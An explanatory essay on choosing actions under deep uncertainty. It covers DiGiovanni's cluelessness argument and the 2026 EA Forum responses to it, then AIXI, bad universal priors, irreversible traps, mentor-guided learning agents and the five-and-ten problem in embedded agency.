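The first premise does not require an agent to know what its idealised self would calculate. If the agent has exactly as much reason to expect a figure of +x as −x, for every x, it can expect zero. But it does have to weigh the reasons on both sides. A donor who points out that malaria nets save lives has given one reason to buy them, and still has to show that it outweighs the reasons against.

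The second premise mainly concerns DiGiovanni's objection that any precise figure for expected value would be arbitrary, whereas Feldman stressed how long it would take to calculate one. The score of a coarse outcome such as "a larger population in 2200" depends on how the agent weights the detailed histories that outcome covers, some prosperous and some full of war, and the evidence may fit many different sets of weights. DiGiovanni also denies that the agent must choose one set as its best guess.

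To support the third premise, he points out that nobody has experience of some things that might determine how much good an action does in total, such as a civilisation spread across space. People trying to do good on a large scale have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project helps or harms, and they have probably not found all such considerations. The possibilities they have thought of may also be a biased sample, for example because people tend to explore ideas they find interesting.

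This premise is much stronger than the claim that the long-term future is hard to predict. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the premise rules out reasonable judgements however carefully someone investigates, and that it is too early to conclude this. DiGiovanni's claim is about the evidence and models that people have now. He allows that people might be able to compare some actions if they had far more evidence and better models of the cosmos, as Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* notes.

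### Expected value as a range

If the evidence permits many sets of probabilities and scores, called admissible valuations, an action has a range of expected values instead of a single one. Suppose a foundation can pay for malaria nets or for wishes, with near-term benefits of 100 and 10 points respectively. For simplicity, assume that only the nets have long-term effects that matter, and that the evidence permits three estimates of the expected value of those effects.

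| Long-term effect of the nets | Nets | Wishes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +300 | 400 | 10 | +390 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| −400 | −300 | 10 | −310 |

The nets are better on the first two valuations and the wishes on the third. The foundation could average the valuations, but the better choice would then depend on how much weight it gave each. Equal weights give the nets about 67 points, far more than the wishes, while weights of 20%, 20% and 60% give the nets −80. DiGiovanni argues that the evidence does not favour one set of weights over the other.

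This does not make the two options equally good. Suppose the supplier adds free soap to each net, worth 20 points in near-term health. If the options were exactly equal, the soap would make the nets better. But it only raises the lowest figure from −300 to −280, so the wishes are still better on the third valuation.

The foundation can, however, compare nets with soap and nets without. Their ranges, −280 to 420 and −300 to 400, overlap almost completely, but the soap adds 20 points on every valuation. (This assumes that the soap has no important long-term effects of its own, which DiGiovanni would question.) Under the rule that decision theorists call "maximality", one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible valuation, and any action that no alternative beats in this way is permitted. The foundation may therefore fund either the wishes or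 the nets with soap, but it can't claim that its choice maximises expected value.

An agent can sometimes justify the claim despite a wide range. If the worst estimate of the nets' long-term effects were −50 instead of −400, the nets would score at least 50 on every valuation and so beat the wishes.

### How far the argument reaches

DiGiovanni's argument is about agents who care impartially about all the consequences of their actions. He accepts that people can compare actions when they understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases. Someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich, for example, knows roughly what food does to the body and has eaten many sandwiches safely. Any reasonable way of filling in the details would give much the same answer about the immediate effects of eating it.

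A developer can therefore often defend a claim about a narrower objective, such as curing a patient's infection within a month. If trials put one antibiotic's cure rate between 85% and 90% and another's between 70% and 75%, and the patient resembles those in the trials, the first drug is better wherever in those ranges the true rates lie. Counting the later harm from resistant bacteria may make each drug's overall value so uncertain that this conclusion no longer holds.

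Even a narrow objective can depend on consequences that the agent's evidence doesn't cover. A couple choosing which city to live in might care only about their own happiness, but the move could change their careers, friendships and children in ways they can't conceive of in advance. Their claim to have chosen the happiest life is much harder to justify than a claim to have chosen the cheaper flat.

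The argument also does not imply that nothing matters. *A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the pragmatic suggestion that people may as well assume the argument is wrong, since they would otherwise have no good reason to do anything. DiGiovanni had already replied that people could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion. A doctor could treat a patient out of compassion without believing that this maximises total welfare.

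Buhler asks exactly where comparisons stop being possible. He begins with a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. Nearly everyone would judge pressing it to be worse than leaving it alone. He then moves gradually towards real decisions. Stopping Donald Trump from trying to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons also seems better than letting him try, but survivors of such an attack might rebuild a civilisation more careful to avoid another. Persuading a government to take nuclear risks more seriously might even make it readier to retaliate. Buhler asks why every choice that people really face must lie beyond the point where comparison is possible.

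A commenter replied that the button is an easy case only because its description includes the long-term consequences. If the button were only labelled "guaranteed overall catastrophic consequences", someone would first have to find out whether the label was accurate. Buhler answered that stopping a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone is still a fairly clear case, even though the AI might fail. So a case can be fairly clear even when the outcome is uncertain, but nobody has shown precisely where the clear cases end.

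### Objections and replies

Many people respond that unknown effects cancel out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. This argument works for the old lady, where the evidence is the same for both actions, but not for the malaria nets, where there are specific reasons on each side. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of an effect is no reason to think its expected value is exactly zero. Learning of a new possible consequence would also change what the agent should expect of the other consequences, so effects that had seemed to cancel exactly would no longer do so.

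Another defence is that the agent can rely on its best guess. Forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions, so guesses about total consequences might too, and even a small advantage would be enough. If a correct choice gains 1,000 points and a wrong one loses 1,000, a guess that is right 51% of the time gains 20 points on average. But if the agent can say only that its guess is right between 45% and 55% of the time, the expected result is anywhere between −100 and +100 points. DiGiovanni points out that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences tend to be accurate. Nobody can check how a donation affected the whole future in the way that a forecaster can check last year's political predictions.

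David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggested in 2020 that clueless agents could choose between actions using heuristics (simple rules of thumb), such as picking the action with the best near-term effects. DiGiovanni answers that someone who justifies an action by its total consequences needs a reason to believe that the rule tracks those consequences. Other reasons for following the rule, such as saving time, don't support the claim that the actions it picks are best.

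Agents who refuse to compare options also seem open to exploitation. The foundation could swap its nets with soap for the wishes, since neither is better, and then swap the wishes for nets without soap for the same reason, ending up 20 points worse off on every valuation. DiGiovanni replies that this argument relies on the principle that an agent should choose at each stage without regard to earlier ones, which he finds much less plausible than his first premise. A foundation that remembered its first swap could refuse the second. The threat of exploitation is also not evidence about whether nets or wishes have better total consequences.

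The hardest objection to answer is that everyday choices share the same defects. People have not listed every way a sandwich could harm them, and they can't measure what their models leave out. They rely on past experience even though they have never eaten this particular sandwich. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. He says a comparison fails only when the unknowns are severe enough for arbitrary choices to reverse it. His answer is plausible for sandwiches, because people have seen the results of a great many meals. But it leaves open how to judge a project with some evidence of success and some serious unknowns, such as a reform whose results are visible for 20 years and then untraceable.

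### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026) invited essays responding to DiGiovanni's argument. It offered $7,000 in prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique strong enough to change the debate. The site published selected entries during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026), from 17 to 23 August.

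Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays were entered. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, did not award the large prize, and the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is limited evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge was defending his own work and the other two had also written about cluelessness. The details of the winning arguments are more informative than the verdict.

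### Actions that are never the best

Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He argues that agents can sometimes rule out an action even if no single alternative beats it on every valuation. Suppose there are three actions and two admissible valuations:

| Action | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
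| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B beats C on both valuations, so maximality permits C if these are the only options. But C isn't the best action on either valuation. Tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both, compared with 4 for C. The agent can therefore justify preferring the coin toss to C, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified.

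Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one admissible valuation, which here means choosing A or B rather than tossing the coin. An agent who follows this advice can claim that its choice is best on a valuation its evidence permits. This is much weaker than claiming that the choice maximises expected value, because A could be uniquely best on one valuation and disastrous on another.

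To use the rule, an agent must recognise actions that are never best. Thornley proposed comparing an action with variants on either side of it. For example, a donor considering a $5 gift could compare it with giving nothing and giving $10. If each dollar does the same amount of good, $10 is best on valuations where the charity helps and nothing is best where it harms, so $5 is never uniquely best. But tossing a coin between $0 and $10 has the same expected value as giving $5 on every valuation, so it doesn't beat the $5 gift. In the comments on the essay, Thornley conceded that his test therefore does not rule out actions. He suggested asking instead whether ideal reflection could lead the agent to judge the action optimal, which is much harder to check.

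Clifton praised the argument but thought that being best on one valuation gives an action very little support, and he did not want that support to override other moral considerations. He also doubted that people can tell which actions are best on at least one valuation. Nor was he convinced that agents who use maximality must prefer tossing a coin.

### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticises maximality because its rankings can change too abruptly. Suppose 999 valuations strongly favour one action and one slightly favours another. Under maximality, neither action ranks above the other. But if the agent decides that the one dissenting valuation is not quite plausible enough to include, the first action becomes better without qualification.

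Vinding suggests asking how strongly the evidence favours an action. One of his measures, which he offers only as an example, takes the midpoint of each action's range of expected values. It divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of half the width of each range:

D = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The value of the nets without soap ranges from −300 to 400, with a midpoint of 50 and a half-width of 350. The wishes are worth 10 on every valuation, so D is (50 − 10)/350, or about 0.11, which slightly favours the nets. Adding the soap raises D to about 0.17, so a small improvement strengthens the case for the nets even though maximality still gives no ranking.

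DiGiovanni mainly worries that the ends of the range are too vague. If the worst estimate for the nets were −400 instead of −300, the nets' midpoint would be zero and D would be about −0.03, which favours the wishes. He sees no reason to think that either the best case or the worst case is further from zero than the other. Vinding replies that a graded measure should still leave fewer cases undecided than maximality does. He suggests comparing the most promising strategy with one that looks especially bad, so that the difference between them is more likely to exceed the vagueness.

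The measure can also change its ranking when the same background effects are added to both actions. Vinding illustrates this with four valuations:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
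| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

Adding the background changes which action has the higher midpoint from A to B, although the agent's choice does not affect the background. Clifton considers this reversal a serious fault in a measure of which action has better consequences. Vinding answers that it may be reasonable to compare expectations about the total outcome, and that the reversal occurs only where maximality gives no ranking. His answer makes the measure difficult to use for total welfare, because the agent would have to estimate the welfare of everyone its choice doesn't affect.

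Vinding thinks the evidence does favour some strategies, such as doing research and building up resources that people can later use in many ways. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* similarly argued that saving money for future use avoids much of the uncertainty that other attempts to help the far future face. DiGiovanni replies that these strategies also have large unintended effects. A research fund, for example, may change which institutions gain power, or speed up work its donors would want to prevent.

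### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

The other second-prize winner, who wrote under the name Impartial Partially, defended "bottom-up" bracketing. An agent who brackets bases its decision on the consequences it is not clueless about. In the bottom-up form, the agent first asks which action is better for each person. It then leaves out everyone for whom the valuations conflict and adds up the effects on the rest. If a malaria net clearly helps a child called Mel and its effects on everyone else are unclear, the agent bases its decision on Mel's welfare alone.

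"Top-down" bracketing instead looks for the largest group whose combined welfare gives a clear answer. The two methods can disagree. The table shows how much better action A is than action B for each of three people:

| | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mel | −5 | −5 |
| Person 2 | +20 | −10 |
| Person 3 | −10 | +20 |
| Total | +5 | +5 |

Whether A or B is better for persons 2 and 3 depends on the valuation, so bottom-up bracketing drops them. Only Mel is left, and she is better off with B. But A has the higher total on both valuations, so top-down bracketing favours A. An agent that brackets from the bottom up can therefore choose an action with lower expected total welfare, given its own evidence. Defenders of bottom-up bracketing would reply that moral reasons come from individuals and not from totals. On that view B may be the right choice, but the agent can't say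 that B maximises expected total welfare.

DiGiovanni finds the case for bottom-up bracketing persuasive in some respects, although he thinks moments of a person's life may be a better starting point than whole lives. He doubts that bracketing will give much practical guidance. A donation to the malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so even after dropping everyone whose interests are unclear, the agent may not know which group's interests weigh more. Mogensen raises the further difficulty that the verdict may depend on how one identifies the same person in different possible futures.

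### Can acting reduce unawareness?

*The Learning Trap*, another entry in the competition, tests simulated agents that can learn from their actions. According to its authorship note, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the entire essay and its code, and the entrant chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, each agent had 500 steps in which it could try ten options of unknown value or take a safe option worth zero. It got an imprecise measurement of the value of each option it tried. An agent with a single prior scored about 661 on average. A second agent, which had a range of priors and chose at random among options that no other option clearly beat, scored about 670. A third had the same range of priors but took the safe option unless another was better on every prior. It never tried anything else and scored zero in all 300 runs.

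That zero follows from the rules. Under the least favourable prior, every untried option is worth −1.5, so the third agent always chooses the safe option and never collects the evidence that might change its estimates. The second agent started with equally wide ranges but learned which options were good by trying them. The second simulation removes this feedback, and a best guess then does no better than a coin toss. This result also follows from the design, which makes the guess independent of the truth, so it doesn't show whether real guesses about the future do better than chance.

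In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field and earn 1 point per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new field is favourable and it earns 2 points per step. Otherwise, it suffers a single loss of c points, earns nothing else on that step and then returns to the familiar field. Over T steps, entering the new field has the higher expected value if:

p > (c + 1) / (T + c + 1)

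If the possible loss is 50 points and there are 500 steps, exploring is the better policy when p is above about 0.09. An agent that can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 can therefore conclude that exploring is better for every value of p in that range, even though it can't say whether the new field is likely to be favourable.

DiGiovanni objects that he never recommended doing nothing. In his view, impartial reasons favour neither acting nor abstaining, and other reasons can decide between the two. He also points out that the agent may not know how much time it will have to benefit from exploring. If p could be as low as 0.15, exploring is better on every valuation only if there are at least 290 steps. An agent that knows only that there will be between 100 and 1,000 steps can't tell whether this condition is met. If the possible loss is 500 points instead of 50, the minimum rises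 to about 2,840 steps.

His remaining objection is that, in the model, a single visit reveals whether the field is favourable or harmful. Real exploration may reveal one important consideration but leave others hidden, and any of those could reverse the agent's conclusion.

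## Would unlimited computing power settle the question?

An agent with unlimited computing power would avoid many of the difficulties described so far, because it could compare every plan and would never overlook an outcome it could describe. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an idealised agent of this kind, called AIXI, which maximises expected reward over every world that a computer program could simulate. But the action with the highest expected reward still depends on the agent's prior, and more computation can't determine which prior it should have started with.

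### An agent that considers every computable world

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI follows the policy π for which this sum is highest:

2^(−K(ν₁)) × V(π, ν₁) + 2^(−K(ν₂)) × V(π, ν₂) + …

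Here ν ranges over all environments that a program could simulate, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following π in ν, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) is AIXI's prior for ν. Each extra bit of program length halves it, so simpler environments start out more probable.

Evidence then changes these weights. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13, so the first begins with eight times the weight. If each actual observation has a probability of one half in the first environment and one in the second, the two environments are equally probable after three observations. After ten, the second is 128 times as probable as the first.

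No computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time and memory. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that computable policies can still score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a table of AIXI's choices for the first 100 steps would score almost as well as AIXI, because later rewards hardly affect the total. Such a table exists, but no general method can work out its entries. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, although *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

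Some objectives have no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to objectives other than a sum of rewards, and requires them to be continuous to ensure that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, any two histories that are identical for long enough must have nearly the same score. Suppose an agent can press a button once, scoring 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t and zero if it never presses. Every policy is then worse than some other, because pressing one step later always scores higher and never pressing scores zero.

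### The prior depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A world that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 500 in another. This matters little for an agent that only predicts, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors when the agent predicts a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

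They prove this with what they call a "dogmatic" prior. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left-hand button, there is a punishing world. This world behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. In a suitably chosen language, the punishing world has such a short program that AIXI gives it a probability of about 99%. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most about 0.01, because its value is 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 in the others. AIXI will therefore keep pressing the left-hand button as long as the expected value of doing so exceeds 0.01.

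Experience doesn't correct the mistake. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world produces exactly what AIXI would otherwise expect, so the 99% never changes. Suppose the agent earns 1 point each time it correctly predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and the favoured policy is right one time in three. AIXI will follow that policy and average a third of a point per digit, although it could average half a point by tossing a coin.

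If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter can find a prior of this kind for any policy, under which each action the policy chooses is the only optimal one. They can also find a prior that makes every policy equally good. For an agent with two actions, they use a language in which each program begins with one bit per step, which determines whether the two actions swap effects at that step. All strings of these bits are equally likely, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

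Anyone who claims that an action maximises expected reward therefore has to specify the prior. Leike and Hutter call AIXI "a relative theory" for this reason. The two doctors who began with different priors for drug A would still disagree if each had unlimited computing power.

The dogmatic language is hard to rule out as contrived because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language, though Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Another proposal is to start from a trusted language and accept only languages that short programs can translate to and from it. This test could still admit a dogmatic language. One with a threshold of 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run programs written in the trusted language. Translation in the other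 direction requires a description of the favoured policy, which is short if the policy is simple. Someone would also have to choose the trusted language.

An agent doesn't always need to settle on one prior, though. Jill can defend prescribing the safe drug without showing that her own prior is right, as long as her critic gives drug A between a 12.5% and an 87.5% chance of being the cure.

### A standard that every policy meets

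Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever language it uses. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if all computable environments are included, so this guarantee gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

If a foolish policy and a sensible one ever lead to different results, there must be a first situation in which they choose different actions. Some computable environment leads to exactly that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the foolish choice and 0 forever after the sensible one. The sensible policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't beat the foolish one everywhere. The rule of maximality permits any action that no alternative beats on every admissible valuation. It becomes just as permissive if the valuations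 include one for every such environment.

### Two doors

Experience doesn't necessarily make up for a poor prior. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but not necessarily the results of actions it never takes. Claiming that the chosen action is optimal requires comparing it with those alternatives. Trying them can be dangerous because some may be traps, which are actions whose damage the agent can't undo.

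Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 point per step forever, and the other to a room that destroys it, so that it earns nothing more. Either door locks behind the agent, and nothing in the corridor indicates which is which. If the agent stays in the corridor, it earns 0.6 points per step.

| Choice | Points per step if the left door is good | Points per step if the right door is good |
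|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 |

An agent can be certain of surviving only if it stays in the corridor, where it never learns which door is better. To learn that, it has to open a door, and whichever it tries first is fatal in one of the two cases. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it has a 50% chance of being destroyed in either case. More computing power doesn't help, because there is no evidence to analyse.

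The agent can still maximise expected reward according to its prior. It should open the left door if it thinks that door has more than a 60% chance of being good, open the right door if that chance is below 40%, and otherwise stay where it is. But if it picks the wrong door, its regret against the best policy grows by 1 point at every step.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a similar choice without the corridor, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They point out that most theoretical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake.

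### Agents that never stop exploring

One response is to require only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is "weakly asymptotically optimal" if the gap, averaged over all the steps so far, shrinks to zero. This standard is lenient in that an agent locked in the room with no reward counts as optimal, because no other action would get it more.

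AIXI does not meet even the weak version, because it may stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions, pictured here as a red and a green button, and a simplified agent that considers far fewer environments than AIXI. The red button always gives half a point. The green one gives nothing until some unknown step, after which it always gives 1 point. The agent assigns a probability of one half to green never giving anything, and spreads the rest over possible starting steps, with earlier ones more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying green at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

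Now suppose the agent tries green at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that green will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Trying it again means giving up half a point for that step and is very unlikely to lead to a reward, so its expected value is at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with red. The agent therefore never presses green again. If green starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent earns half of what it could from then on, although each choice maximised expected reward given its prior and evidence.

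Extra exploration can fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by the probability it currently gives each one, acts for a while as though that environment were the real one, and then picks again. The true environment keeps coming up, so the agent keeps testing the policy that is best in it. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, and other exploration methods achieve strong asymptotic optimality.

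Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that, for any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent has no recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second result "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that can't destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

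The proof begins by supposing that the agent eventually stops trying something, such as jumping off cliffs. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more jump. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can't ignore that possibility, so it has to keep jumping. If each jump has a 0.1% chance of destroying it, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 jumps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

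For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it may still arise but become increasingly rare. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the disaster will come. But it shows that an agent can't be sure of approaching the best policy in every computable environment without taking risks that a careful agent would refuse. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI tends to stop exploring.

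The problem largely disappears in environments without traps. Leike and Hutter cite a result for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state. If the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, the policy that maximises expected reward under its prior becomes strongly asymptotically optimal. A developer may be able to rely on results like this for a program that learns a video game, since it can restart after every defeat, but not for a surgical robot, which can permanently injure a patient.

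### When the truth is not on the list

Learning guarantees of this kind usually assume realisability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If this assumption fails, more evidence may not help.

Suppose an agent is betting on a coin and considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, with equal priors. The coin is rigged to alternate, starting with heads. After each pair of tosses, the agent has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, so it again considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The next toss lands heads, and the agent then gives the following toss a 58% chance of landing heads, but it lands tails. The agent will repeat this mistake forever, although the true rule is simpler than either of its hypotheses.

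AIXI would quickly discover the alternation, because it considers every computable environment. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI may not be among those it considers. If two of them played chess, neither could be sure that its hypotheses included a correct one about its opponent.

Real agents are in a worse position because they are smaller than the worlds they act in. An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. Its world includes that memory and everything else, so the world can be in far more states than the agent can represent. A short program may still describe a very large world, just as a few equations describe the motion of many planets. An agent might therefore have the right hypothesis but be unable to work out what it predicts, and the agent couldn't check the hypothesis against most of what happens.

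Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally acts at random. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best achievable reward. The proof still relies on a version of realisability called a "grain of truth", which requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its future rewards. Those probabilities depend partly on the agent's own later choices, and the known way to meet the condition uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

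Kim and Lee cite an earlier proof that no deterministic agent is guaranteed to come within 0.25 of the best value eventually in every computable environment. With a discount of 0.9, their conditions for bringing AIQI within 0.05 of the best value let it act at random once in 2,000 steps for as long as it runs. If one of its ten actions is always fatal, random choices at that rate are enough to leave it less than a 1% chance of surviving 100,000 steps. The optimality guarantee still holds if the agent is destroyed, because it covers only what the agent can achieve from its current position.

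### Asking someone who knows

An agent doesn't need to try both doors if someone who already knows which is safe can guide it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from a mentor, it may let the mentor choose its actions, and otherwise it maximises expected reward. They proved that the probability of deferring shrinks to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's way of choosing, and that Mentee doesn't keep planning further ahead as time passes.

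In a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps, a simplified version of Mentee earned more reward, averaged over 20 runs, than its mentor, which knew how to avoid the traps but otherwise moved at random. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. When it isn't deferring, it can still destroy itself if it wrongly expects a dangerous action to yield a high reward.

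Plaut and colleagues don't require the agent to begin with any hypotheses about its environment. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They proved that its average regret per step, compared with the mentor, and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero. This holds even if some mistakes are irreversible and the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. But the agent must have a measure of similarity that it can use to judge whether what it learned in one situation applies in another. A robot surgeon that treats two patients as similar because they have the same age and weight could make a fatal mistake if only one of them is allergic to the anaesthetic.

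Learning can also be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on average regret then takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

Even if the developer can show that the robot matches its mentor, a human surgeon, the robot could still be far from the best if the surgeon always uses an outdated technique. According to Plaut and colleagues, an earlier result by Kosoy shows that an agent can eventually do as well as possible if its mentor never takes an unsafe action and always has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses. A developer who relied on it would also need grounds for believing that the surgeon sometimes uses the best technique, even if nobody yet knows which one that is.

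## Can an agent reason reliably about its own choice?

AIXI reasons about its environment from outside, but a real agent is part of the world it acts in, so its own choice is one of the facts it can reason about. To show that its action is best, the agent has to say what would happen if it took each of its options, although it will take only one. If it works out which one it will take before it has finished comparing them, the comparison can fail.

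The formula for expected value uses Pr(O | a), the probability of outcome O given action a. This is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the action. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, both probabilities are zero, so Pr(O | a) is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an ideal reasoner that knows its own program should always know what it is going to do, so it faces this problem in every decision.

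### The five and the ten

Their main example is a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. The agent cares only about money and gets whichever note it takes. It runs this program:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets x, and if it takes the ten, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
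3. Otherwise, take the ten.

This looks safe, because the ten really is worth more. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. To see why, let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the five.
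3. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. The agent knows its own program and can follow steps 1 to 5, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof.
8. The agent finds it and takes the five.

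Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. It shows that such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, then it is true" only for statements that the system can prove anyway.

The proof uses a sentence L, defined as "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, and by combining this with L it can prove S. So S has a proof, and by step 5 S is true. This shows that if L has a proof, S is true, which is what L states, so the system has proved L. It can then prove that L has a proof, and S follows from this and L.

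The agent makes no logical error. The second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and "if it takes the ten, it gets a million" is true for the same reason. Neither statement shows what the ten is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of S a "spurious proof". Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof remains valid and the agent never takes the ten to see what happens.

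The difficulty also affects reasoners with limited resources. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems that have limited resources for writing and checking proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences like L. It offers two replacements that avoid the contradiction, but an agent with a consistent logic still needs a way to work out what would happen if it took an action it doesn't take.

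### Repairs and their costs

One objection is that the example is rigged. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* considers an agent that acts only on a proof of S, and argues that a program built to look for one arbitrary statement isn't trying to maximise anything. Demski and Garrabrant's agent looks for more than one statement, but they admit they "slightly cheated", because a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the outcomes of the two actions, and take whichever note the proof favours.

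If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proof that each note pays its face value is short. If the payment instead depends on a long calculation that always gives the same result, the genuine proof becomes much longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Garrabrant had also conjectured that proof length could help to identify the real consequences of an untaken action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent and a world in which proof length gives an answer that seems intuitively wrong.

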